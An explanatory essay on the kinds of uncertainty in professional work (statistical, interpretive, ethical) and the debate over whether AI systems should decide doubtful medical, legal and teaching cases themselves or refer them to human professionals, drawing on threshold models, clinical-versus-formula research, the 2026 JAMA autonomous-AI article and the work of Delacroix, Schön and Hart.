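# Should AI Resolve Uncertainty Itself or Leave Its Interpretation to Human Professionals?

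## Kinds of uncertainty in professional work

Doctors, judges, teachers and other professionals often have to make decisions when the facts are unclear, or when the facts are clear but people disagree about what to do. AI systems now take part in such decisions. Most give advice, but a few act alone. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs in a Utah pilot programme.

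People hold three main views on what AI should do with a doubtful case. Some want it to calculate how uncertain the case is and act on the result. Others think much of the doubt is a matter of interpretation, which AI should help professionals reason about but leave them to settle. A third group wants AI to decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. Which view seems sensible depends a good deal on the kind of doubt, and three cases show how much the kinds differ.

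### A hospital, a surgery and a courtroom

When a hospital patient is struggling to breathe, the doctor usually suspects pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). The doctor has to choose quickly, because pneumonia calls for antibiotics, heart failure for drugs that drain fluid, and COPD for steroids, but early tests often fail to distinguish the three. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021), in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, studied 1,618 such patients at a Michigan hospital and found that 155 had more than one of these causes, including 13 who had all three. The doctor therefore faces three yes-or-no questions, and more than one answer may be yes.

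Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, describe a family doctor whose patient comes in often with vague physical complaints that keep changing. The pattern might indicate domestic abuse, and the doctor wonders whether to write that down. A note would alert colleagues, and statutory guidance to the UK's Domestic Abuse Act 2021, reproduced in the Royal College of Nursing's *Domestic Abuse and General Practice*, asks health professionals to record suspected as well as actual abuse. But an abuser can see the note on the screen during an appointment, or force the patient to log in to the online record, and may become more dangerous after finding it. Feder, Shacklock and Johnson (2021), in *Guidance on recording domestic abuse in the electronic medical record*, therefore tell British practices to hide every such entry from online access.

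In a hypothetical case, a judge must apply a statute that adds years to the sentence of anyone who "carries" a gun during a drug deal. The lawyers agree that the defendant's gun was locked in the glove compartment of the car, but they disagree about whether that counts as carrying it.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the case itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the system does not know but could learn.

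Suppose that 60% of all patients with the same X-ray, blood results and age have pneumonia. A system that had this exact figure still could not be certain whether a particular patient has it. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. If the system's training data included only four such patients, it would also be unclear whether the right figure was 60% or 20%. That uncertainty is epistemic, and data from more patients would reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, makes the same distinction. Anyone who knew the exact probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if the probability were spread over several diagnoses.

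One common way to measure the two is to train several versions of a model and compare their answers. Let ten versions each give a probability $p_i$ of pneumonia, with average $\bar p$. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} H(p_i) + D$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of doubt that is zero for a certain answer and one bit for a fifty-fifty one. The sum on the right is the average doubt within each version and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. $D$ is what remains, the disagreement between versions, and stands for epistemic uncertainty. If all ten versions give 50%, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five give 0% and five give 100%, the average is again 50% and the total again one bit, but now all of it is epistemic. A doctor who sees only "50%" cannot tell these situations apart.

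The field is less tidy than this. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that a rival definition measures epistemic uncertainty by the number of hypotheses still under consideration. By that definition, the five-against-five split shows almost none, since only two hypotheses remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated, and so gave nearly the same information. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the problem to researchers using only two words for more than two distinct quantities.

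The boundary also depends on what one can observe. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. For the breathless patient, ten thousand more records of X-rays and blood results might not reduce the doubt, while one ultrasound of the heart might resolve it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not chance, does not shrink with any amount of the usual data, and disappears after a single observation of another kind. A statement that more information would help is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which information.

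### Interpretation and values

The judge's doubt fits neither word. Even a film of the whole drug deal would not show whether the defendant "carries" a gun that is in a glove compartment. Delacroix and her co-authors call this kind of doubt hermeneutic; a plainer name is interpretive uncertainty. It remains because people can legitimately read the same situation in several ways. Elliott (2025) argues in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* that discretion and ambiguity are often necessary in public decisions, and that designers who treat all uncertainty as a defect may remove something useful.

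Ethical uncertainty is doubt about which values should govern a case. Delacroix and colleagues classify it as a kind of interpretive uncertainty because, they argue, human values are unfinished and keep developing.

The abuse case shows both, and there is evidence about what professionals do in it. Drinkwater, Stanley and colleagues (2017), in *Juggling confidentiality and safety*, interviewed 42 family doctors and 12 practice nurses in England about one written scenario, in which a patient, Sarah, tells the clinician that her partner Danny has hit her and describes his controlling behaviour towards their three children. One doctor would have headed the entry "domestic violence". Another would probably have headed it "depression" and put the rest in the free-text notes. Thirteen clinicians would also have made an entry in Danny's record, some so that a colleague could raise the matter with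 him. Another thirteen said they would not, some because they had only an allegation and many because Danny might read it and retaliate. The main tension the researchers found was between confidentiality, which protects Sarah, and sharing information, which protects the children.

Not all of this disagreement is interpretive. Nine of the clinicians did not know how to record abuse, and at the time there was no national guidance on which codes to use. Four years later Feder, Shacklock and Johnson answered one of the disputed questions with a rule that nothing about a victim's disclosure goes into the perpetrator's record. A professional body can evidently settle some doubts that looked permanent in the interviews. But the rule still rests on a choice between values, and it covers only disclosures, so a doctor must still judge whether four visits for headaches add up to a suspicion of abuse.

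### One case, several kinds

Most real cases involve more than one kind of uncertainty. Whether somebody is hurting the family doctor's patient is a question of fact, so the uncertainty is epistemic, and a disclosure could resolve it. How to read the pattern of visits is a question of interpretation, and what to do about the record is largely an ethical one. The breathless patient's case involves interpretation as well as prediction, because the physicians in the Michigan study had to rate how likely it was that each disease was "a primary reason" for the breathing failure. Two doctors who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a mild infection in a patient with a failing heart is a primary reason or a minor one. If the patient is frail and wants to go home, how aggressively to treat them is a matter of values.

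Authors also classify the same case differently. LaRocco and colleagues, writing about AI that prescribes drugs, describe a patient for whom several drugs are defensible and the evidence favours none of them. They call this uncertainty aleatoric, an irreducible clinical ambiguity. Under the definitions in *Beyond Quantification*, it would be interpretive once the choice depended on what the patient cares about. A trialist could call it epistemic, since a good trial comparing the drugs might settle it. Each label is reasonable, but the remedy differs with the label. Aleatoric uncertainty calls for displaying the odds, interpretive uncertainty for talking to the patient, and epistemic uncertainty for running the trial.

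### Knight's distinction

An older distinction comes from economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for doubt that can be measured and "uncertainty" for doubt that cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. A fire insurer, for example, can estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. With uncertainty, there is usually no such group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The breathless patient's case is close to risk, since hospitals see many similar patients. The judge's case may be closer to uncertainty, since it's possible that no court has applied the statute to a glove compartment before.

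Knight himself softened his distinction between risk and uncertainty. He observed that a person making a single decision treats the two alike and turns even a hunch into something like odds. He added that when we cannot group situations, we can still group a given person's judgments about them, and that these judgments show some regularity within narrow limits. Delacroix and colleagues accept Knight's two categories and propose a third for situations where it is unclear whether the judgment should be expressed as a probability at all.

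### Calibration and reference answers

One can check stated confidence by grouping judgments, even about quite different matters. If a doctor or an AI system makes 100 statements at 70% confidence and about 70 prove right, the source is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 prove right, it is overconfident. Calibration describes the whole group, so a single 70% statement that proves wrong is almost no evidence either way.

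A calibrated source can also be useless. In the Michigan group, 31% of patients had pneumonia. A system that printed "31%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated on that group but wouldn't help the doctor tell which patients were more likely to have pneumonia.

Judging whether a diagnosis proved right is also difficult, because somebody has to decide what the right answer was. Researchers call the answer they score against the reference answer, or often "ground truth". For the Michigan patients, physicians read the record of the whole hospital stay, including how each patient responded to treatment, which the doctor at the bedside could not yet know. They rated how likely each disease was, from 1 (very likely) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the ratings and assigned the diagnosis if the average fell below 2.5. So if one physician gave pneumonia a 1 and another gave it a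 4, the researchers recorded the patient as not having pneumonia, and that label did not show that the physicians had disagreed.

The disagreement that was lost was substantial. Reviewers agreed with one another 78% of the time on pneumonia, 79% on heart failure and 94% on COPD. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance alone and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47, 0.48 and 0.56, respectively. 23% of the patients had only one reviewer. Jabbour and colleagues also tried a second method on the same patients, using diagnosis codes and the drugs given. It found 650 cases of pneumonia, while the physicians found 508. The reviewers' verdict is probably better, but a system's score depends on which method the researchers use.

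Reference answers are harder to find in the other two cases. A later disclosure or a conviction could confirm the family doctor's suspicion, but it would not show whether the doctor was right to record it. A panel of experienced colleagues could judge that, but the 2017 interviews suggest that the panel would have split. When it is unclear who is abusing whom, the 2021 guidance does not require clinicians to judge and recommends the neutral code "History of domestic abuse". For the judge, the closest equivalent to a reference answer is a higher court's ruling, but that settles the point by authority, and the higher court's judges may themselves disagree.

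### What an AI system can do with a doubtful case

An AI system that meets a doubtful case has roughly five options, and it can combine them.

- It can decide, by giving one answer or by acting, as when it renews a prescription. The answer may appear bare or with a flag that marks it as low in confidence.
- It can state a confidence. In a later experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, showed clinicians a score from 0 to 100 for each cause of breathlessness, with 50 as the line between unlikely and likely. Kirchhof and colleagues think numbers work best when the recipient is another program, which can apply a threshold to them. For people they prefer words.
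- It can list the options, for instance the competing drugs with a relative confidence for each. A stricter version is the prediction set, a list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90 times in 100. A system that writes text can add why it is unsure and what information would help.
- It can ask a question. Often the doubt exists only because the user left something out, and one reply removes it, though too many questions will drive the user away. The question can also be a prompt to the professional. For the abuse case, *Beyond Quantification* has a sample message suggesting that the pattern of visits deserves attention to family dynamics, and perhaps more time for the patient to talk.
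- It can hand the case over. Withholding an answer is abstention, and passing the case or part of it to a person is deferral. In the 2025 experiment the two went together, and they applied to single questions within a case: a clinician might see scores for pneumonia and COPD and, in place of the score for heart failure, the message "the model defers to you".

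## The case for computing uncertainty and acting on the result

A doctor who waits for certainty is still making a decision, because a patient who is struggling to breathe either gets antibiotics in the next hour or does not. People who want AI to decide doubtful cases argue that, since someone will act on incomplete evidence anyway, it is better to work out the odds and the stakes openly and act on the result.

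### The treatment threshold

Suppose that needless antibiotics do 1 unit of harm and that missing a pneumonia does 9. Write $p$ for the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A doctor who treats risks the needless harm, which comes to $(1-p) \times 1$ on average. A doctor who holds back risks the missed case, which comes to $9p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.10$, so the doctor should treat whenever the probability exceeds 10%. If missing the disease is $r$ times as bad as treating needlessly, the general rule is to treat above

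$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed this threshold in 1975, according to *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024). Under the rule, a patient with a 12% chance of pneumonia should get antibiotics even though they probably don't have it. In the Michigan group, 31% had pneumonia, so a doctor who accepted the nine-to-one ratio and knew nothing else about a patient would treat that patient.

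Pauker and Kassirer later added testing to the method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which uses two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and between them a test is worth its risks. With this method, a doctor can also work out when it is worth getting more information before deciding.

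A doctor's decision to treat or wait implies a number, even if the doctor refuses to state one. Withholding antibiotics at a 20% chance of pneumonia makes sense only if a missed case is less than four times as bad as a needless course. Nixon and colleagues suggest using the formula in this direction when nobody can quantify the harms. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%. Treatment is justified only if holding back would be about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They doubt the ratio is that high, given the side effects of antibiotics and the low chance of a serious infection, so they advise waiting. They reach that answer without quantifying the harm of antibiotic resistance.

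Researchers can also infer thresholds from doctors' decisions. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians' answers about written cases implied that they would treat once the probability of flu reached about 63%. By the formula, they behaved as if needless treatment were 1.7 times as bad as a missed case. In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, doctors' decisions about giving hospital patients drugs to prevent blood clots implied a threshold of 0.55%, as if a missed clot were about 180 times as bad as a needless dose. Probably few of these doctors had either ratio in mind.

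Doctors may also confuse how likely a disease is with how harmful it would be to miss it. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* surveyed 553 primary care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of common diseases both before and after seeing test results. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* later found the same among 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Nixon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the practitioners in the first survey reported how ready they were to act, and so counted the danger of missing the disease twice. If so, their pneumonia answers imply that they treated a missed case as 15.8 times as bad as a false alarm, close to the ratio of 14.7 that Nixon and colleagues derive from an older study. A doctor who believed the probability was 10% would then have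 reported about 64%. Whether the doctors misjudged the probability or mixed it with the harm of a missed diagnosis, a system that keeps the two separate lets a colleague or patient check each one.

The costs are the weak part of the method. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* compared five reasonable ways of setting the threshold for clot prevention. The resulting thresholds differed more than tenfold, and the share of patients who counted as high-risk differed more than a hundredfold. Even with perfectly calibrated risk estimates for every patient, a hospital could still not know whom to treat.

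Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that few clinicians use the threshold model, because its thresholds have looked implausibly far from what doctors do. They think one reason is double counting. For a patient who has had one clot and may have another, the "disease" is the event the drug prevents, so the model counts the same harm in both the probability of disease and the loss from having the disease. They would instead treat when the risk of another clot exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a blood thinner caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots, the threshold would be 2.5%. For a patient who dreads a bleed twice as much as a clot, it would be 5%. Someone who favours computing would handle ethical uncertainty this way, by including the patient's values as a multiplier.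 But the multiplier has to come from the patient, not from data about other patients.

### Formulas against experts

Applying the threshold also requires a probability, and psychologists have spent nearly a century comparing people's predictions with those of formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Burgess made predictions by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

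A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia bears more directly on interpretation. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings, some as open to interpretation as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Adding up the figures in Grove and Meehl shows that the scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, against 45% for the psychiatric staff. Defenders of formulas like this example because people did the interpreting and the scale only added up their ratings. The staff seem to have gone wrong in combining their impressions, since the scale did well with similar ones.

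In a 1954 book, Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 such studies that existed and found that the statistical method had done at least as well as the experts in every one. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies, on subjects from diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as 60% correct versus 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Experience and training made little difference, and the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

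The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found an advantage, but described it as only "somewhat greater accuracy". Grove and Meehl add that a formula usually costs less than an expert, so a tie should count in its favour. They also argue against using both as a compromise, because somebody has to combine the facts about a person into one prediction, either in the head or by a rule, and when the two methods disagree only one can prevail.

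This is strong evidence, but for a narrower claim than its defenders sometimes make. Every study scored predictions against an outcome, so the research covers whether a parolee reoffended, not whether parole was the right policy. Grove and Meehl also excluded comparisons in which the experts could reserve judgment on hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. That made the comparison fair, but we can't tell from the count how well experts do when they can decline to judge.

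### Disagreement between professionals

Another argument is that professionals can judge the same case very differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call unwanted variation between judgments that should agree "noise". Their book, *Noise*, describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 cases. In one fraud case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. Executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%, as when one asks for $9,500 and the other for $16,700.

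Patients and defendants don't choose which professional they get, so their outcomes depend partly on chance. A formula removes that element of chance because it gives the same answer to the same facts every time. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but its operator can measure and reduce the variation. A consistent formula can still be wrong, and it will repeat its mistake in every case, but a hospital can find and correct one repeated mistake more easily than the individual habits of fifty clinicians.

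How much of the disagreement is error depends on what the professionals disagree about. Two underwriters who price the same warehouse so differently cannot both be right about its risk. But two judges may differ because one cares more about deterrence and the other about the chance of reform, and a formula would settle that only by adopting someone's view of which matters more. Kahneman and his co-authors mainly recommend better procedures for human judgment, such as having several people judge independently before they confer, so those who would hand the decision to AI are taking the argument further.

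### The JAMA forecast

The most prominent recent statement of the view appeared in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They believe that large language models already match or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

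- getting the medically relevant information out of a patient
- drawing up the list of possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines
- managing chronic disease

They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose skill.

Emanuel and colleagues make a more contentious claim about supervision. From experiments in medicine and other fields, they conclude that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to catch its errors will probably make the results worse. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians, by contrast, both want AI to assist a doctor who makes the decisions. The conclusion also reverses the ranking in a recent book by the physician Robert Wachter, who predicted that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's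 "economy class".

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel argued that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. Suppose such a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, and a doctor overrules it ten times. If the doctor fixes that mistake but replaces nine correct answers with wrong ones, the number of errors rises from one to nine. If the system were right only 80% of the time, the same doctor would have 200 mistakes to find and could do a lot of good.

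The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that doctors can't tell the system's mistakes from its correct answers. A doctor who overruled the system only when it was obviously wrong, such as when it had the wrong patient's blood results, would improve even a very accurate system. The second is that each case has a single right answer. The fourth task on the list is prescribing in line with guidelines, which already reflect a committee's weighing of benefits and harms. If a doctor departs from a guideline because a frail patient wants to go home, a scorer may record an error even though the doctor has changed the aim of treatment.

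The authors forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive work in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the limits they acknowledge: most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, a few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI, and current robots can't perform surgery or deliver a baby on their own.

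Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile column in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care, and that the journal's press release called the article a "peer-reviewed study" when it was an opinion piece. These are good reasons to check the trials themselves before relying on the article's summary of them, though they don't make the evidence wrong.

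### People without a doctor

So far the comparison has been between AI and an available professional, but often no professional is available. McCormick (2026), in *As a family doc, I'm not ready to surrender*, strongly opposes replacing doctors, yet reports that the next free in-person appointment at one practice in a rich country is three to four months away. For somebody with a cough that can't wait, the alternative to an AI's answer may be no answer, so the AI doesn't need to be better than a good doctor to be worth having.

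*RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States. The same week, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

Access is a good argument for offering AI to people who have nobody to ask. It is a weaker argument for removing the doctor from a consultation that has one, unless the saving pays for care elsewhere. Poorer patients who could afford only AI would get worse care than patients with a doctor if Wachter is right, but better care if Emanuel and colleagues are right.

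### Replies from physicians

The AMA answered within days. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an emergency room to leave them to a language model. That question is about patients' preferences, which can change. Whyte gave a better reply in remarks quoted by The Medical Republic, where he granted that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but argued that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". A framework that the AMA published the same month makes physicians responsible for "navigating uncertainty, balancing competing risks" and fitting decisions to each patient's goals, but it does not show that they do this well. The AMA also has an interest here, since it represents physicians, whose work is in question.

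In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) concedes to the other side that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management when it has a tidy set of facts, and that doctors sometimes get in the way. Wachter objects by comparing doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that installs an automatic door saves a salary, then discovers that the doorman did more than open the door. Doctors also do more in a consultation than diagnose and choose treatments, and Wachter expects patients to keep valuing those other contributions.

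Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman kills nobody, whereas physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compare keeping a doctor in charge to keeping people at the wheel of cars with automatic safety features, which by their figure kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The comparison works for misdiagnosis because everyone agrees that missed heart attacks and crashes are bad. It helps less where people disagree about which outcome to aim for. Emanuel and Baker-Butler allow for this in principle, since they ask whether a doctor's other contributions outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping the doctor involved. They think not, while Wachter says that time will tell.

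Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, raises a different problem, based on the history of measuring quality of care. Health researchers usually divide quality into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals spent decades improving the processes that were easy to measure, but patients did not always do better as a result. All five tasks in the *JAMA* article are processes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure.

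The Kenyan result counts against assuming that better processes lead to better health. It doesn't test AI working alone, since clinicians still made the decisions, and Emanuel could argue that they reduced the benefit of its advice. Ranji's objection also applies less to the older research on formulas, which often checked predictions against what later happened to people. But those studies only compared predictions, and predicting relapse more accurately doesn't by itself prevent it.

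Emanuel accepts that AI needs more testing on real patients and told Southwick that the main obstacle is the lack of arrangements for regulation, liability and payment. Regulators and insurers are unlikely to make those arrangements without better evidence from real patients.

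## The case for leaving interpretation to professionals

The case for computing is strongest when people agree on what counts as a good result. In a paper published in November 2025 in a new journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Delacroix and her fourteen co-authors start from cases where people don't agree, such as a family doctor who suspects abuse and wonders whether to record it. Delacroix is a law professor, but most of the others work in computer science. If tests and symptoms suggest a 70% chance of a bacterial infection, they are happy for a system to display that figure, but they object to systems that can express no other kind of doubt.

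### The argument

*New research highlights critical moment for shaping AI use in primary care* (2025), a King's College London news item, gives the example of a GP whose patient has a bruised arm and mentions a fall. An AI system reports a 60% likelihood of domestic abuse. Delacroix doesn't dispute that figure, but the doctor still has to decide whether to record the suspicion, and the figure can draw attention away from that decision.

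A treatment threshold works for pneumonia because a higher probability always makes antibiotics a better choice. But raising the probability of abuse from 60% to 90% does little to help a clinician decide whether to write a note, since the note's benefit and its danger are both greatest if the suspicion is right. A longer calculation could include the chance that the partner sees the note, but somebody would still have to weigh confidentiality against the children's safety, as the clinicians in the English interviews did.

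Delacroix and colleagues also think the way a system expresses doubt changes what a professional looks at. A probability directs the doctor's attention to one variable, here whether abuse is happening, while an open question about the patient's life can lead the doctor to notice things nobody had listed as variables. They take this idea from the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought much of morality lies in seeing other people accurately. In a 2026 interview, Delacroix added that systems which can communicate only measurable doubt risk making every other kind of doubt seem unimportant.

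Data scientists have made a similar complaint. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Uncertainties* (2021) distinguishes statistical doubt about an estimate from doubt about whether a measure means what people want it to mean. According to the blog, data scientists and executives tend to fixate on statistical doubt because only that kind has formal recognition.

The argument also applies to whole professions. A doctor feels uneasy about a case, talks it over with colleagues and gradually works out what was wrong. Over many such conversations, a profession's idea of good care changes. In an earlier paper on democratic debate, Delacroix (2025) describes conversations that lie between private intuition and public argument, in which people can try out thoughts they aren't yet ready to defend. Professionals now have some of these conversations with AI. If the AI replies with a percentage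 or a verdict, the conversation may stop before the professional has said what was troubling them. The authors have the same worry about mathematical methods for combining rival moral views, because they think these methods favour agreement over discussion.

They conclude that systems limited to measurable doubt will weaken both the skill of reading a situation and the conversations through which a profession revises its norms. They expect the damage to grow as AI agents pass results to one another. For example, one agent could estimate a 60% chance of abuse, another could enter a code in the record, and a third could send a follow-up letter to the patient's home, without anyone considering whether it was safe to write anything down.

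The claim that some doubts are matters of interpretation is well supported, since informed people disagree about the abuse note and the glove compartment even when they have the same facts. The claims about attention and professional decline are empirical, and the paper has no data on either. The best illustration of its argument is in another work, Delacroix's *The art of AI conversation*, which describes a British GP called Emily who advised a patient by phone to wait for further test results. He and his family reacted angrily. Emily knew that he had struggled to get support for his children, and feared that her defensiveness had made things worse. Her colleagues were too busy to talk, so she described the call to ChatGPT and came away better able to explain what had gone wrong.

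Delacroix argues that a reply that expressed no doubt might have taught Emily that there was a single right way to handle the call. People who hedge in a delicate conversation are often inviting the other person to speak as well as admitting that they could be wrong, and Delacroix calls such a hedge a "humility marker". In a piece for King's College London, Delacroix says that the scenario is authentic and that the conversation worked because of how the system expressed doubt. But the only reported result is that Emily understood the call better and felt more confident. Confidence is an odd measure of success for people who worry about false certainty, and a system that simply reassured her might have had the same effect.

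### Schön's swamp

Donald Schön and H. L. A. Hart made much of this case decades earlier and in more detail, though Delacroix and colleagues cite neither. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön (1983) attacked the idea that professional work consists of applying science to a given end, which he called Technical Rationality. The idea works when people agree about ends, because "How ought I to act?" then becomes a question about means, which experiments can answer. A doctor who recognises measles, for instance, can turn to the standard treatment.

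In many situations, though, nobody has yet settled what the problem is. Before engineers can work out how best to build a road, somebody has to choose which road to build, and that choice mixes geography, money and politics. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, the planners have to work out again what the problem is. Schön called this problem setting. He argued that applied science can't do it, because people have to set a problem before they can apply a technique to it.

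He pictured professional practice as a landscape with high, hard ground, where theory and technique work well, and a swampy lowland of confusing problems. The problems people care about most are in the swamp. Professionals who prefer firm ground may distort a case to fit their methods, by overlooking data outside their categories or blaming "personality" when their advice fails. His account is perhaps the clearest description of what could go wrong with the 60% figure. Reporting it treats the problem as whether there is abuse, when the doctor's problem may be how to keep a frightened patient coming back.

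Schön's evidence included the computer models that analysts built for almost every kind of problem after the Second World War. He reported that they worked in inventory control and logistics but generally failed in business management, housing policy and criminal justice. That verdict is more than forty years old, and it needs qualifying. Burgess's count predicted parole failures better than psychiatrists did, so a messy case in what Schön would call the swamp can still contain a question that a formula answers well.

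### Hart's park

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but there are reasons for and against calling roller skates or a toy electric car one, and no convention settles the matter. Hart said that rules have an "open texture", meaning that they do not decide borderline cases, so whoever applies a rule to one must choose between open alternatives. The choice need not be arbitrary, because a judge can ask whether the toy car is enough like a real one in the ways that matter, given what the rule is for.

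Hart also explained why more careful drafting wouldn't remove the problem. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they miss. The people who banned cars from the park chose quiet over drivers' convenience. If they never thought about children in toy cars, they had no intention about them for a judge to discover. When a case involving a toy car arises, somebody has to choose between quiet and the children's pleasure, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

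The same may be true of the gun in the glove compartment. If the legislature never considered the question, an AI system that predicted the court's ruling perfectly would be predicting a choice, not finding an answer that existed before the ruling. A system that applied one fixed reading of "carries" to every case would at least be consistent, but Hart thought fixing a meaning this way settles future cases "in the dark".

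Hart gives professionals only limited support, however. He thought that people need rules they can apply themselves in large areas of life, and he complained that legal theorists tend either to ignore the uncertainty of rules or to exaggerate it. His explanation also suggests a use for AI. Before lawmakers vote on a rule, a system could show them thousands of awkward cases, including toy cars and glove compartments, and they could decide many of them in advance. People would still make the choices, but fewer would be left to judges. Hart would probably have replied that people understand what is at stake only when a real case arises.

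Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought Hart gave too much weight to the wording of rules. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's insistence that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. His counterexample was a military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller was right, a system that uses a rule's wording to separate clear cases from doubtful ones will sometimes classify a doubtful case as clear.

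### Prompts, indicators and revision by the profession

In the abuse case, Delacroix and colleagues would replace the score with a prompt to consider family dynamics and give the patient more time to talk. For teachers, they propose a "contestability indicator", a mark in AI feedback that separates technical problems in an essay from points on which cultures differ and comes with open questions. They give the example of a student's essay on religious themes in literature but don't develop it.

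Suppose the essay is about *The Merchant of Venice*, in which Shylock, a Jewish moneylender, has to become a Christian as part of a court's judgment. The student argues that the play ends happily for him because his soul is saved. One system might lower the mark for cultural bias, and another might praise the grammar and ignore the issue. With the indicator, the feedback could look like this:

- **Technical:** The second paragraph runs two sentences together, and the point about the trial needs a quotation.
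- **Contested:** Readers disagree about whether the conversion is an act of mercy. How might a Christian in Shakespeare's first audience have seen it? How might a Jewish reader see it now?

The teacher would still decide whether the essay deals with the issue well enough and what mark to give.

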